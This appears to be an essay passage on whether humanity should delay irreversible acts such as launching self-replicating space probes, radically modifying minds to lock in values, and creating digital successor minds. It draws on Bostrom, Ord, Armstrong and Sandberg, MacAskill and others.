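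Saphores and Carr study a case where delay is irreversible too. A planner can pay for equipment to reduce emissions of a long-lived pollutant. The planner cannot get the money back, but the pollution that builds up during a delay will last a long time. When there is little uncertainty about how much pollutant will accumulate, either waiting or acting immediately may be better. When there is enough uncertainty, the planner should reduce emissions immediately, because expected damage grows with the uncertainty while the cost of the equipment stays the same.

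The urgent act in Saphores and Carr's model is protective, so their result does not mean that great uncertainty favours launching probes. That act is more like adopting a minimal framework, which might be expensive and hard to dismantle but could prevent permanent damage while people deliberate. The result gives some reason to adopt such a framework before anyone is sure it is necessary. It also means that a supporter of delay has to count what people lose by waiting.

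### What delay costs in space

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated the loss from delaying space settlement while stars burn energy that no one uses. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10¹³ stars, and that an advanced civilisation could extract 10⁴² computer operations per second from each. If simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second, each century of delay loses the potential for about 10³⁸ human lives. A more cautious estimate, which assumes ten billion biological humans around each star, is still more than ten trillion potential lives lost per second of delay.

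Waiting also means permanently losing access to some distant galaxies, because space is expanding. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates that about three galaxies a year become impossible to reach even at the speed of light. About 20 billion are still reachable, so the annual loss is only about one part in five billion.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | About 0.02% |
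| 10 million years | About 0.2% |
| 100 million years | About 2% |
| 1 billion years | About 20% |
| 10 billion years | About 80% |

By the same estimate, spending 10,000 years on reflection would lose about 30,000 galaxies, or roughly two millionths of the total. In *The Precipice*, Ord argues that the fraction lost is what matters, and that it does not support "a grand strategy of haste". A year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of success, or the quality of what people did in each galaxy, by more than one part in five billion. The calculation assumes that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts.

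Bostrom also concludes that safety matters more than speed. He calculates that, because galaxies last for billions of years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. On Ord's figures, a 1% chance that a rival takes everything is about as bad as waiting 50 million years. Anyone who cares mainly about the total amount of good in the future should therefore worry much more about what other people might do during the reflection than about the galaxies humanity would lose by waiting.

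How large these losses seem depends on one's moral views. Bostrom's numbers matter most to people who think that creating happy lives is good and that each life counts equally, however many others there are and whenever it is lived. He notes that the loss is still enormous if these assumptions are only partly true. It is much smaller for someone who discounts the future heavily. At 1% a year, a benefit in 1,000 years is worth less than one twenty-thousandth of the same benefit today, so distant galaxies hardly matter. People who expect space settlement to contain more suffering than happiness may welcome the delay.

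Delay can do much more harm on person-affecting views, which concern the welfare of people who exist now or will exist anyway. On these views, the trillions of possible people who never come to exist lose nothing, but almost everyone now alive would die during a century's delay. Bostrom argues that if advanced technology could let some of these people live extremely long lives, they would stand to gain enormously from its early arrival. Someone with a person-affecting view would then have to weigh the risk that people die of old age while waiting against the risk that haste kills everyone.

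This is mainly an argument against delaying medicine and the technologies that support it. Ord's long reflection would not halt such progress, so people could have much longer lives before anyone settled another galaxy. Pausing only settlement would harm them far less than delaying medicine, unless they needed resources from other star systems to keep living well. Bostrom is unsure how much people would gain from such resources, since great wealth does not seem to make people today dramatically better off. But he thinks future technology might make it easier to turn wealth into well-being.

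## Space settlement and self-replicating probes

If a rival took everything while others deliberated, the others would lose far more than the galaxies they lose by waiting. A party could do this only if it could build an industry in the solar system, launch probes that multiply at their destinations, and defend what it took. The expansion of the universe would eventually carry the most distant settlements out of contact for good.

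### An industry around the sun

The most detailed calculation comes from Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), who estimated in *Eternity in six hours* how hard it would be for humanity to send probes to every galaxy it could reach. They wanted to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens when the universe has had so much room and time to produce them. They considered what known physics allows, whether or not anyone plans to do it. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything that nature does, including self-replication and intelligence, and to automate any task they can perform.

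The energy would come from a Dyson swarm, a set of mirrors and collectors that orbit the sun and catch most of its light. Machines would take Mercury apart for the material. They would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface, use a tenth of the energy to launch material into space, and take five years to turn the usable half of that material into collectors. The new collectors would beam energy back to Mercury, so the machines could dig faster.

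On these assumptions, one square kilometre of collectors would supply enough energy in five years to lift the material for nearly 700 more. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the planet would be gone in about 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four. Such rapid growth would make a small head start very valuable, because a party that began five years late would have less than a hundredth of its rival's power while both were still growing. But the 31 years start only when the machines exist, and nobody can build them yet.

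### Six hours of sunlight

Most of a probe's weight is for braking. The launcher, perhaps a long electromagnetic gun, stays at home, so the probe needs no fuel to set off. Nobody at the other end will catch it, though, so it has to carry fuel to slow itself down. In Armstrong and Sandberg's main case, the part that must arrive intact, the replicator, weighs 30 grams. The rocket equation, adjusted for relativity, gives the mass at launch:

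m₀ = m₁ × exp[artanh(v/c) ÷ (I/c)]

Here m₁ is the mass of the replicator, v is the probe's speed, c is the speed of light, and I is the effective speed of the rocket's exhaust. For a fusion rocket, I/c is about 0.084. Stopping a 30-gram replicator from 80% of the speed of light therefore takes a probe of 13.6 tonnes, a figure Armstrong and Sandberg round up to 15.

The energy for the whole project follows in four steps:

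1. A 15-tonne probe at this speed has a kinetic energy of (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − 0.8²) ≈ 1.67. This comes to 9.0 × 10²⁰ joules.
2. About 762 million bright galaxies are within reach at this speed. Sending two probes to each, in case dust destroys one, takes 1.52 billion probes and 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules.
3. The sun produces 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. If the swarm turns a third of this into useful power and the launchers pass on half of that, the probes receive 6.33 × 10²⁵ watts.
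4. Dividing 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules by 6.33 × 10²⁵ watts gives about 21,600 seconds, or six hours.

Other rockets give different results:

| Braking rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass with a 30-gram replicator | Bright galaxies in reach | Launch time with a 30-gram replicator | Launch time with a 500-ton replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
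| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The six-hour launch estimate depends heavily on the size of the replicator. Armstrong and Sandberg chose 30 grams partly because a small acorn weighs about a gram and can grow into an oak. Their upper limit of 500 tons comes from a very conservative design published in 1980. Launching 500-ton replicators would still take little time by cosmic standards, but no party could finish before its neighbours noticed.

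Armstrong and Sandberg think their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency are the most vulnerable. If space held ten times as many large dust grains, they think it would be difficult to get beyond the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes ours.

A party with more modest aims would not need a Dyson swarm. At the same launcher efficiency, launching one fusion probe would take about three years of humanity's present energy use, and launching one antimatter probe would take about three days of it, if someone could make and store the antimatter cheaply. So someone might be able to launch a single probe long before anyone could launch a billion.

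### Multiplying at the destination

A replicator would land on an asteroid or planet, build solar collectors and factories, and eventually launch its own probes at every star in the galaxy. Because each launch site would aim at all its targets directly, two or three generations of probes could reach nearly every star.

The economist Robin Hanson imagined settlers spreading from star to star. Over many generations, those who expanded fastest and left least behind would dominate. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that two or three generations leave little opportunity for such evolution, so one civilisation might keep the motives of all its colonies much the same. If they are right, whoever designed the first probes would greatly influence everything that followed, as would any mistake in the design.

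### Holding what the probes take

If star systems take far fewer resources to defend than to conquer, a condition called defence-dominance, conquest might no longer redistribute territory as it has in the past. Some owners might sell or give systems away, but MacAskill argues that the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge has tried to work out whether defenders would have the advantage. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours explains the argument by imagining a war between two neighbouring galaxies, whose civilisations have harnessed every star and have nothing useful left to invent. The attacker has three main weapons.

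Lasers would give no warning, because nothing travels faster than light. If lasers across an entire galaxy fired at once, they might deliver 10³⁵ watts to a planet-sized target, enough to blow the Earth apart in a few thousandths of a second. But an attacker in Andromeda would see its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would need another 2.5 million years to arrive, so the attacker could hit a planet on a predictable orbit but not a habitat that kept changing course at random.

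Fast projectiles could steer towards such a habitat, but if they travelled at 90% of the speed of light, the defender would have up to a quarter of a million years' warning. The defender would only have to push them slightly off course, which takes far less energy than launching them.

Invasion ships seem the least promising. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes Millidge's main reason, which is that the ships cannot count on finding equipment at their destination to slow them down, so they must carry braking fuel that the attacker also has to accelerate. Wiblin adds that their exhaust would be visible for thousands of years as they slowed, and that they would then face an enemy with all its industry close at hand. Millidge also suggests that attacking a civilisation scattered across a galaxy would be largely futile.

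Sandberg's *Space races* gives another reason to expect settlers to keep what they hold. A defender that could convert matter into energy could threaten to burn its resources before an invader got them, leaving the invader with a loss. The threat would deter an invader that wanted the resources, but not one that mainly wanted to stop the defender from using them.

These arguments are stronger for galaxies than for star systems, because an attacker in a neighbouring system would have far less space to search. When a laser beam from four light-years away arrived, the information used to aim it would be eight years old, compared with five million years for a beam from Andromeda. If a habitat had changed its speed by one metre per second, it would be about 250,000 kilometres from its expected position after eight years, and about 158 billion kilometres after five million.

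A new settlement would also lack most of the defender's advantages. The civilisation Millidge describes in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* has sensors across its galaxy and billions of mobile habitats, while a replicator that has just landed has neither. Dyson swarms are vulnerable too, because an enemy can predict the positions of the stars they surround. Attackers may well have the advantage around the Earth today, as Brian Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space*, published in a US military journal. Millidge's essay opens with a warning that Millidge is not a physicist and could easily be wrong about specifics.

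Defence-dominance is therefore plausible for old, dispersed civilisations that are far apart, but much more doubtful for young ones close together. Settlements might change hands violently for a time before the survivors became too strong to remove. Their holdings could still last, but the survivors would not always be the first to have arrived.

### Settlers beyond the reach of later law

Because the expansion of the universe is speeding up, clusters of galaxies will lose all contact with one another in roughly 100 billion years. Governing distant settlements would become impractical much sooner, because a settlement in Andromeda that asked Earth for permission would wait five million years for a reply.

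*Space races* concludes that people need to agree on ground rules before they lose the ability to enforce them. Sandberg and others have argued that most of the value of the universe's resources comes from using them in the very distant future, and that using them too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10³⁰. A rule that rewarded settlers for using up matter quickly could therefore waste almost all of that value, even if the settlers never fought.

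In *Outrunning the law*, Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015) ask what would happen if a powerful group tried to police a weaker one in space. They expect the competing groups either to flee at a large fraction of the speed of light or to expand massively and claim as many resources as possible. Both would be fairly easy for any reasonably sized spacefaring group that could automate its industry and use new resources.

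*Eternity in six hours* describes two ways a group might escape the authorities. A persecuted sect or a criminal gang could aim for the edge of the reachable universe. By the time the authorities worked out which way the group had gone, the expansion of space could have made it impossible to catch. Alternatively, a large number of people could leave in every direction, hoping the authorities could not chase them all.

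The surest way to prevent this would be to get everywhere first. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a dominant group might send "police probes" to most of the universe, even if it did not want to use the universe for anything. The probes could stay there unobtrusively and stop unauthorised changes.

Using police probes to keep the galaxies unclaimed would be awkward for supporters of a long reflection, because the government that sent them would itself be making a first move on the largest possible scale. Even if the galaxies stayed empty, whoever controlled the probes would decide what could happen there. Stopping unauthorised launches at home would be less drastic, but it would work only if somebody could detect them in time.

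People could also build every probe to obey certain rules wherever it went. A ban on creating beings that suffer could then apply even in Andromeda, where no police could enforce it. But if nobody could change the rules after launch, people would have to settle them beforehand, and the long reflection is meant to avoid such early commitments.

### Taking the sun and taking the stars

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill identifies two first moves. A country or company could seize resources within the solar system, or it could claim the stars beyond.

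The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the sun's light. A party that captured most of the rest would have about a billion times the energy the Earth receives from the sun, and could outgrow every other country without attacking any of them. Other countries could still respond early on, since they would be only minutes or hours away by radio and might be just as strong. Responding would be much harder after the swarm of solar collectors had grown a thousandfold.

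Claiming other stars would do much less for a party that wanted power on Earth. Even at nearly the speed of light, a probe to a star 100 light-years away could send nothing home from there for about 200 years. Such a claim would appeal more to people who planned to live for a very long time, or who cared strongly about what eventually happened around those stars. But almost all the resources that anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, so dividing up the stars might decide who gets them.

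The two moves are closely connected, because a party that controlled the sun's energy could launch more and faster probes than anyone else, and might be able to stop others from launching. Threats of war might not restrain such a party. The forum writer Jordan Stone doubts that a superpower left out of interstellar expansion could credibly threaten mutual destruction to get half of the galaxy, because its leaders would be risking their lives and their country now for a share of resources they might never see.

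MacAskill considers three ways to allocate the stars. Under "finders keepers", the groups that were most powerful at the time of settlement would get the most, and could then stay powerful indefinitely. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. A planned allocation could avoid both problems, but if its principles were wrong, the mistake could be just as permanent.

Anyone allocating star systems would have to decide who gets a share. Equal shares for everyone alive today would leave out future generations, and equal shares for digital people could reward whoever made the most copies. Some people don't want to own a distant star. MacAskill also asks how many systems people should leave as nature reserves, what owners may do with their systems, and whether groups should govern some of them together. He doesn't claim to know the answers. He expects that without a decision, whoever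 seizes a system first will keep it, and he thinks settlement may begin only a few years after people realise it is near.

Temporary leases would let people use the stars without settling who should own them forever. They would work only if the landlord kept some means of enforcing them, such as control over how the probes were built, because defence-dominance would also protect a tenant who refused to leave when the lease ran out.

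### Could later probes overtake the first ones?

An early launch does not guarantee an early arrival. Suppose that one probe sets out to cover a distance L at speed v₁, and another follows after a delay d at a higher speed v₂. *Space races* points out that the later one arrives first if

L/v₁ > d + L/v₂

A probe travelling at half the speed of light would take 200 years to reach a star 100 light-years away. A probe at 80% of the speed of light would take 125 years, so it could leave 74 years later and still arrive first. A probe at 99% of the speed of light could overtake one at 80% on the way to Andromeda, even if the slower probe had left almost 600,000 years earlier.

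A party could also overtake its rival by gathering resources first. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of the solar system's resources launches immediately and reaches a target 200 light-years away in 240 years. A weaker group would need 361 years if it launched directly, but it arrives in 214 years by first settling nearby systems and using their energy for a faster launch. This works only if the weaker group spends about 7 to 40 years gathering resources, and the stronger group could have prevented it by claiming the nearby systems itself.

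Better designs might also help a later probe. *Eternity in six hours* assumes that a probe does nothing until it arrives. The forum post *Relativistic Colonization* considers a probe that copies itself on the way, so that its descendants reach a whole galaxy together. Even if this probe left ten thousand years after one of the first kind, its descendants could reach most of the galaxy before the earlier probe's had spread more than about 20,000 light-years from where it landed.

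The speed of light limits how late a correction can come. If a probe travels at speed v to a destination at distance L, nothing sent more than L/v − L/c after it can overtake it before it arrives. For a star 100 light-years away and a probe at 80% of the speed of light, that limit is 25 years. For Andromeda, it is 625,000 years at 80% of the speed of light and about 25,000 years at 99%. A civilisation that deliberated for 10,000 years could still overtake even a very fast probe to Andromeda, but it would have lost the chance to overtake probes to nearby stars early in that period.

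Even if a later probe overtook the first, that would not necessarily reopen the question, either. The later probe might settle the galaxy itself, which would replace one first mover with another, or keep the galaxy empty, which would make it a police probe. People at home would also need the resources to win the race. Sandberg finds that when both sides know each other's plans, the one with more resources wins. If one party seized most of the solar system, the rest of humanity could not correct that party's launches, which is another reason to prevent such a seizure.

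### The case for restraint

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues against rapid expansion in his 2020 book *Dark Skies*. According to Boston Review, he would slow and regulate the race into space and give up some projects, without abandoning space altogether. He would shelve a Mars colony while states strengthened the Outer Space Treaty.

Deudney expects distant settlements to become separate species with separate governments. They would have good reasons to distrust one another and to arm themselves, possibly with asteroids. Even a single independent colony on Mars could threaten Earth, since it is much easier to drop things onto our planet than to lift them off it. Colonies in constant fear of attack might also accept harsh rulers. Bleddyn Bowen, who writes about the politics of space, considers Deudney's critique necessary but doubts his hope that cooperation in space will spread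 to other matters.

In 2018 the philosopher Phil Torres reached a similar conclusion from Thomas Hobbes's argument that people without a common ruler would live in a state of war. Torres expected expansion to produce many species with different cultures and religions, and thought no government would be able to keep the peace between them. They would either fight or live in constant fear of attack, causing suffering on an enormous scale.

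The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, accuses Torres of treating very different projects as one. A message takes minutes or hours to cross the solar system, and years or decades to reach nearby stars. Ćirković considers the delay to nearby stars comparable to communication delays in ancient empires, especially if people live much longer. He thinks Torres's worries begin to apply only when messages take thousands or millions of years. He finds no support for the idea that a Mars colony would be more likely than staying on Earth to lead to new species and deadly wars.

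Ćirković is convincing about distance, but a colony close enough to govern may still refuse to obey. London could send orders to its American colonies within weeks, and they rebelled anyway. Deudney worries about Martian independence and weapons, which quick communication doesn't remove. Still, people on Earth could negotiate with a Martian colony, inspect it or cut off its supplies, none of which they could do with a colony in Andromeda.

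Ćirković also disputes Torres's suggestion that future weapons might destroy entire galaxies. Pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, the energy released by converting more than 3,000 suns entirely into energy, and would last tens of millions of years or more. This is a good objection to galaxy-destroying weapons, but Torres could make the same argument with weapons that destroy only planets, and Wiblin's laser would be more than powerful enough to do that.

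Ćirković's remaining objections are less persuasive. He traces human aggression to natural selection and expects our successors to leave it behind. He concedes that they could still fight over goals or ideologies, but says Torres must show that such conflicts would be common. Designed minds might well be peaceful, but two of them could still want the same star for different purposes. Ćirković also argues that Torres's reasoning would justify repressive control over people who stay on Earth. That would be a serious drawback, though a ban on interstellar launches could restrict ordinary life far less than a ban on cultural and biological change would.

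If defenders have a large advantage (defence-dominance), the wars that Deudney and Torres fear are less likely because conquest isn't worthwhile. But a cruel or foolish settlement is then almost impossible to correct from outside. If attackers have the advantage, a bad settlement is less likely to last, but war is more likely. Both cases give some reason for restraint, though an advocate of restraint can't count the full danger of war and the full danger of permanence at once.

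Caleb Peppiatt's 2026 book, *The Case Against The Stars*, relies more on suffering than on war. It considers factory farming on other planets, new biospheres full of wild animals in pain, tyrannies, and vast numbers of digital minds in misery. As Peppiatt summarises the argument, people should not do something now if four things are true:

- It is effectively irreversible.
- It carries a non-negligible risk of catastrophe, even if nobody can say how bad the catastrophe would be.
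- Nobody can reliably prevent that catastrophe under present conditions.
- People can postpone the act without giving up comparable benefits.

Peppiatt thinks that launching self-replicating probes, seeding other planets with microbes and founding self-sufficient colonies that can expand further all meet these conditions. Peppiatt concludes only that people should not begin yet, and this conclusion would no longer hold once they could reliably prevent the suffering.

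The last condition is the easiest to dispute, because a party that expects a rival to go first may lose a great deal by waiting. The argument is therefore stronger for humanity as a whole, or for countries bound by an enforceable agreement, than for one country acting alone. Some people also think that settlement would protect humanity from extinction, in which case postponing it would leave humanity at risk for longer.

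Peppiatt exempts settlement within the solar system, arguing that people can govern it more reliably. This fits Ćirković's point about distance, and the exemption would let people build Moon bases and perhaps cities on Mars while they deliberated about the stars. But a company could build a Dyson swarm without leaving the solar system. If the swarm captured most of the sun's energy, the rest of humanity might be unable to stop the company from launching probes, or to send faster ones after them.

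## Radical self-modification

Someone could alter their own mind so that no argument would ever persuade them again. Other people might not notice this as easily as a company building a Dyson swarm, and many would consider it a private matter. But in passages quoted in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill names both locking in values and spreading across the stars as irreversible actions that humanity should put off, perhaps for many centuries.

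### How a mind could fix its own values

People can already try to change what they want by finding new friends, reading different newspapers, meditating or taking drugs, but they can't be sure of the result. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill says people will probably become able to choose their beliefs and preferences precisely. A religious zealot might then make himself unshakeably certain that his religion is true, and a political extremist might give himself an irrevocable preference for his party to show his loyalty.

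No evidence can change the zealot's certainty, which makes it different from ordinary strong belief. If someone who is 99.9% sure of a religion finds evidence that is 10,000 times more likely if the religion is false, their confidence should fall to about 9% by Bayes' rule. But someone who gives the religion a probability of exactly 1 will stay at 1 whatever they learn. The party loyalist doesn't need false beliefs, since he could know that his leaders were corrupt and still want them to win.

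MacAskill also describes preferences that protect themselves. For example, someone might choose to want to obey a certain religious teacher, and to want never to lose that wish. Almost any goal gives a person some reason to keep it, because they are more likely to achieve it if they still want it next year. People rarely act on this reason, since they have many goals and aren't sure of most of them, and prospective parents even expect to acquire new ones. But if the disciple learned that his teacher was a fraud, and a doctor offered to remove his wish to obey, he would want to refuse unless some other desire was stronger, and he could already have weakened his other desires.

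Digital people could make such changes most easily, because their beliefs and preferences would exist as code or the numerical weights of a neural network. Anyone who understood these well enough could edit them directly. A biological person would need changes to neurons and the chemicals that carry signals between them, and the brain would keep changing afterwards.

Digital minds would also find it easier to stay the same. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that digital error correction could preserve a mind for millions of years with almost no risk of copying mistakes. A mind that keeps learning might still drift, since humans seem to store their values across many habits and intuitions that experience can alter. To prevent this, an institution run by AI systems could consult the original, as in MacAskill's AGI-enforced constitution, regularly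 reset the systems, or take a majority vote among copies with different experiences. In the extreme, it could forbid any philosophy that might raise doubts. A digital zealot could use the same methods on himself. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that all this depends on a mastery of artificial minds that nobody had when they wrote.

### Whether the later self's approval counts

Some changes might be permanent in practice even if nothing prevented people from reversing them. For example, people might discover a state of consciousness so pleasant, or so full of apparent meaning, that everyone who entered it chose to stay. Nobody knows whether such a state exists. If it does, the people in it would presumably recommend it, and it's hard to say how much their recommendation should count.

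The philosopher L. A. Paul opens her 2014 book *Transformative Experience* with a chapter called "Becoming a Vampire", in which all your friends have become vampires and say they would never go back. You can't know what being a vampire is like without becoming one, and your friends' enthusiasm is suspect because they now have the preferences of vampires. Paul thinks people face the same difficulty when they decide whether to have a first child, or when a person born deaf considers a cochlear implant. She suggests choosing based on whether you want to discover who you will become.

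The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes one argument that the choice is less obscure than this. If everyone enjoys looking into a mystery box, it seems rational to look, even though nobody can describe what they see. But this reasoning works only if the box leaves people's standards unchanged. If looking made everyone glad to have looked, whether the experience was wonderful or worthless, their gladness would not be evidence of its value.

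Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2010) makes the case for trusting the later self. In it, a possible future self tells a present-day human how good its life is and hopes the reader will choose to become it. The letter might be accurate, but the aliens who replace people in the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* could have sent a similar one, so the reader can't tell from the letter alone whether becoming its sender would be good.

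The philosopher Nicholas Agar uses the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* to argue against radical enhancement, his term for taking human abilities far beyond their present limits. In the film, aliens replace humans with "pod people" who have no troubling emotions and want everyone else to join them. Agar worries about transformative changes. McBain (2014) explains that these alter people in a way that both causes and justifies a significant shift in how they evaluate much of their own experience, beliefs or achievements. According to Davies, in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, Agar accepts that being a pod person isn't objectively bad. He still thinks a human would be wrong to become one, even knowing that they would be glad afterwards.

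Davies thinks the argument doesn't need to appeal to distinctively human values. A young radical who fears becoming a ruthless capitalist like her father has reason to resist the change, or at least to make it harder for her older self to act on her new values, even though those values are human too. Someone who has always hated having emotions might lose little by becoming a pod person. On this view, the strength of a person's reason to resist a change depends on how much their present values mean to them.

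But the earlier self can be wrong too. A review of Agar's *Truly Human Enhancement* (2013) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that segregationists in the American South also saw integration as a threat to their fundamental values. If that were reason enough to resist change, they would have been right to refuse anything that made them less racist.

Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, would count both selves by combining a person's past, present and future values into a weighted total. Suppose a woman rates her present life at 7 out of 10 and a convert's life at 2, but would rate the convert's life at 10 after converting. If her present view has weight *w*, converting scores 2*w* + 10(1 − *w*), which exceeds 7 if *w* is below 0.375. If she weighted each self by how long it would last, and expected to live another thousand years, her present view would hardly count. Almost any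 change that guaranteed her later approval would then score higher than staying as she is. Paul objects that Pettigrew's method treats future selves as if they were other people, and that it may be impossible to compare the ratings of such different selves.

Neither the earlier nor the later self can reliably judge a change to the standards they judge by. The later self's approval is better evidence that the change was good if that person is still able to regret it, as people usually are after education. Sebo and Paul (2021), in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, argue that such choices limit both individual and collective planning. A society that permitted a popular modification could find a century later that almost everyone approved of it, but that approval might be very weak evidence that the modification was good.

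### When a private change affects everyone

MacAskill worries about people who radically modify themselves and will hold power for an extremely long time. Until now, even the most stubborn rulers have died. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Without outside interference, such a regime could last indefinitely.

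Longer lives would slow change even without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances largely because older scientists die and a new generation takes over, and MacAskill thinks moral progress may work the same way. If medicine eliminated ageing and disease, and accidents killed one person in 2,000 each year, half of today's voters, judges and company owners would still be alive in almost 1,400 years. They would also have more reason to hold on to power, since they could expect to enjoy it for longer.

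A long life wouldn't necessarily keep a person's values from changing. Agar doubts that human memory could sustain a person's identity for more than two hundred years, though his reviewer replies that enhancement might also strengthen memory. If Agar is right, a thousand-year-old senator might have little in common with the person first elected. The danger of values becoming permanently fixed is greatest when people can both live indefinitely and control what their future selves will want.

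People without power might modify themselves because others expect it. MacAskill thinks there could be strong social pressure to adopt an unshakeable abhorrence of views that one's community considers racist, communist or otherwise unacceptable. Anyone can lie when swearing an oath of loyalty, but a brain scan might prove that a modification was real. Once most members of a party had given this proof, the rest would look like traitors. This pressure could be dangerous even when the view in question really is abhorrent, because the same method would have let Aristotle's contemporaries make their acceptance of slavery permanent.

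Competition could have a similar effect. *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) compares people to strands of RNA in a laboratory experiment that shed whatever they didn't need and outcompeted the original. As technology loosens the constraints on human life, people who discard traits they no longer need may outcompete those who keep them, even if nearly everyone would have preferred to keep them. Fixed goals could be an advantage too. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* that an AI system might change its own goals to cooperate and bargain better. Similarly, a human negotiator who could prove he was incapable of breaking a promise might get better terms than one who kept an open mind.

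One proposal, *decoupling deliberation from competition*, would let AI systems compete on people's behalf while the people work out what they want. This would relieve the pressure to modify oneself for an advantage, but people could still ask their AI systems to lock in whatever they already believed. In the discussion of the proposal, one participant put the risk from failures of this kind at well over 50%. Another guessed 10% for failures that the wisest people alive could avoid, mostly because people might be able to lock in a poor view, and a further 10% for failures that are harder to avoid. These figures are all personal judgements.

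Finally, parents might pass their changes on to their children. MacAskill expects that people could eventually choose the preferences of their biological children, and heritable genome editing already raises the problem that a child can't consent. If a zealot makes his daughter's faith permanent as well as his own, she is no longer free to reject it, and he loses one of the people most likely to argue with him.

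### The liberty objection

A ban on self-modification, unlike a ban on launching probes, would govern what people may do to their own minds. Liberal societies let adults convert to demanding religions, take lifelong vows and devote themselves to causes that their neighbours find absurd. Any meaningful freedom of conscience covers the decision to hold a belief permanently. To enforce the ban, a government might have to find out what people had done to their own thoughts, and few people would trust any government with that power.

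Not all of the people affected are zealots. An alcoholic might want to lose his craving for drink permanently, so that he couldn't bring it back in a weak moment. A man with violent urges might want to become incapable of acting on them. These changes are self-protective, and they are valuable because they are hard to undo.

The ban might also last for their whole lives. A reflection of 10,000 years would span 125 consecutive lifetimes of eighty years, so the ban would be permanent for almost everyone who lived under it, even if humanity called it temporary. By Pols and Romijn's definition, the ban could itself be irreversible for these people, since they might never get another chance at the life they wanted. They would make this sacrifice for a deliberation whose results they would never see.

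*On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), an essay on the blog Crooked Timber, complains that MacAskill gives little attention to conscience, and that the needs and views of people now alive are "a drop in the bucket" in his overall position. That complaint would apply strongly to a ban on self-modification, because the ban would use the lives of present people to benefit later people, even if it benefited trillions of them.

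The regulator can't easily reply that people will be better off without the change. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) consider the liberal idea that the law should ask whether people are better off by their own lights. This test may have no single answer for transformative choices, because people might be happy with their choice either way. Paul and Sunstein think other measures of welfare might settle the matter. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* presents a hard case for those measures by imagining a pill that replaces a man's desires and, without deceiving him about anything, leaves him better off on every measure based on his own attitudes. Someone who wants to stop him from taking it must appeal to something other than how his life will seem to him.

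The objection is weaker if medicine advances during the reflection, as Ord expects. Someone who could live for a million years would lose only a small part of their life by waiting 10,000 years, although they would still have to wait on grounds they might reject.

### A narrower rule

Supporters of a pause could give up the general ban and restrict only people who hold lasting power, only changes that block later revision, or only cases where both are true. The last version would not restrict the alcoholic, or the zealot until he sought high office. It is by far the easiest to defend, because a ruler's fixed beliefs close off other people's options as well as his own.

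Heads of government, generals and the controlling owners of the largest AI companies would clearly count as powerful. They could accept the restriction as a condition of the job, much as some officials must sell their shares. But someone might modify himself first and seek office later, so the rule would have to disqualify him, possibly for centuries. Voters might object, since a candidate who had made himself incapable of taking bribes could be very popular.

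Ordinary citizens can also hold power together. If 30% of voters permanently fixed their loyalty to one party, its opponents would need more than 71% of the remaining votes to win a majority. The rule would not cover any of these loyalists, because none would be powerful enough individually. Extending it to all of them would bring back the general ban, at least for political beliefs.

Deciding which changes block revision is harder. MacAskill's example of a disciple who wants to keep wanting to obey is a clear case. But suppose a woman removes only her curiosity about other religions. She could restore it at any time, but without it she never will. The same problem arises with a blissful state that nobody chooses to leave, and a rule against locks would not cover it.

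Inspectors who understood a digital person's code well enough might be able to compare it before and after a change. For biological people, governments could license clinics and equipment instead of examining minds. Either method would be more acceptable for candidates for high office, who could avoid it by not standing, than for the whole population.

Another possibility is to allow strong modifications only if they switch themselves off from time to time. The earlier self, who would remember what the new life was like, could decide whether to go back. This would partly answer Paul's worry, because the person would be choosing from experience. If people returned to the blissful state after a month of clear thought, it would be much harder to justify keeping them out. But withdrawal might distort the choice, and a zealot who thought that a month of doubt could damn him would never agree to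 the condition.

Any of these rules would have to take effect before the people it was meant to restrain secured their power. A ruler who had already made his beliefs permanent would control the inspectors, and no argument could persuade him to submit to them.

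## Creating successor minds

A ruler who could create people who already shared his beliefs would not need to change anyone's mind to have loyal subjects. Most writers on successor minds focus on digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience, because software is easy to copy and edit. Creating digital minds could close off options because humanity might owe them duties it can't get rid of, they might outnumber existing voters, and one generation could choose the values of the next.

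### Duties that begin with the new mind

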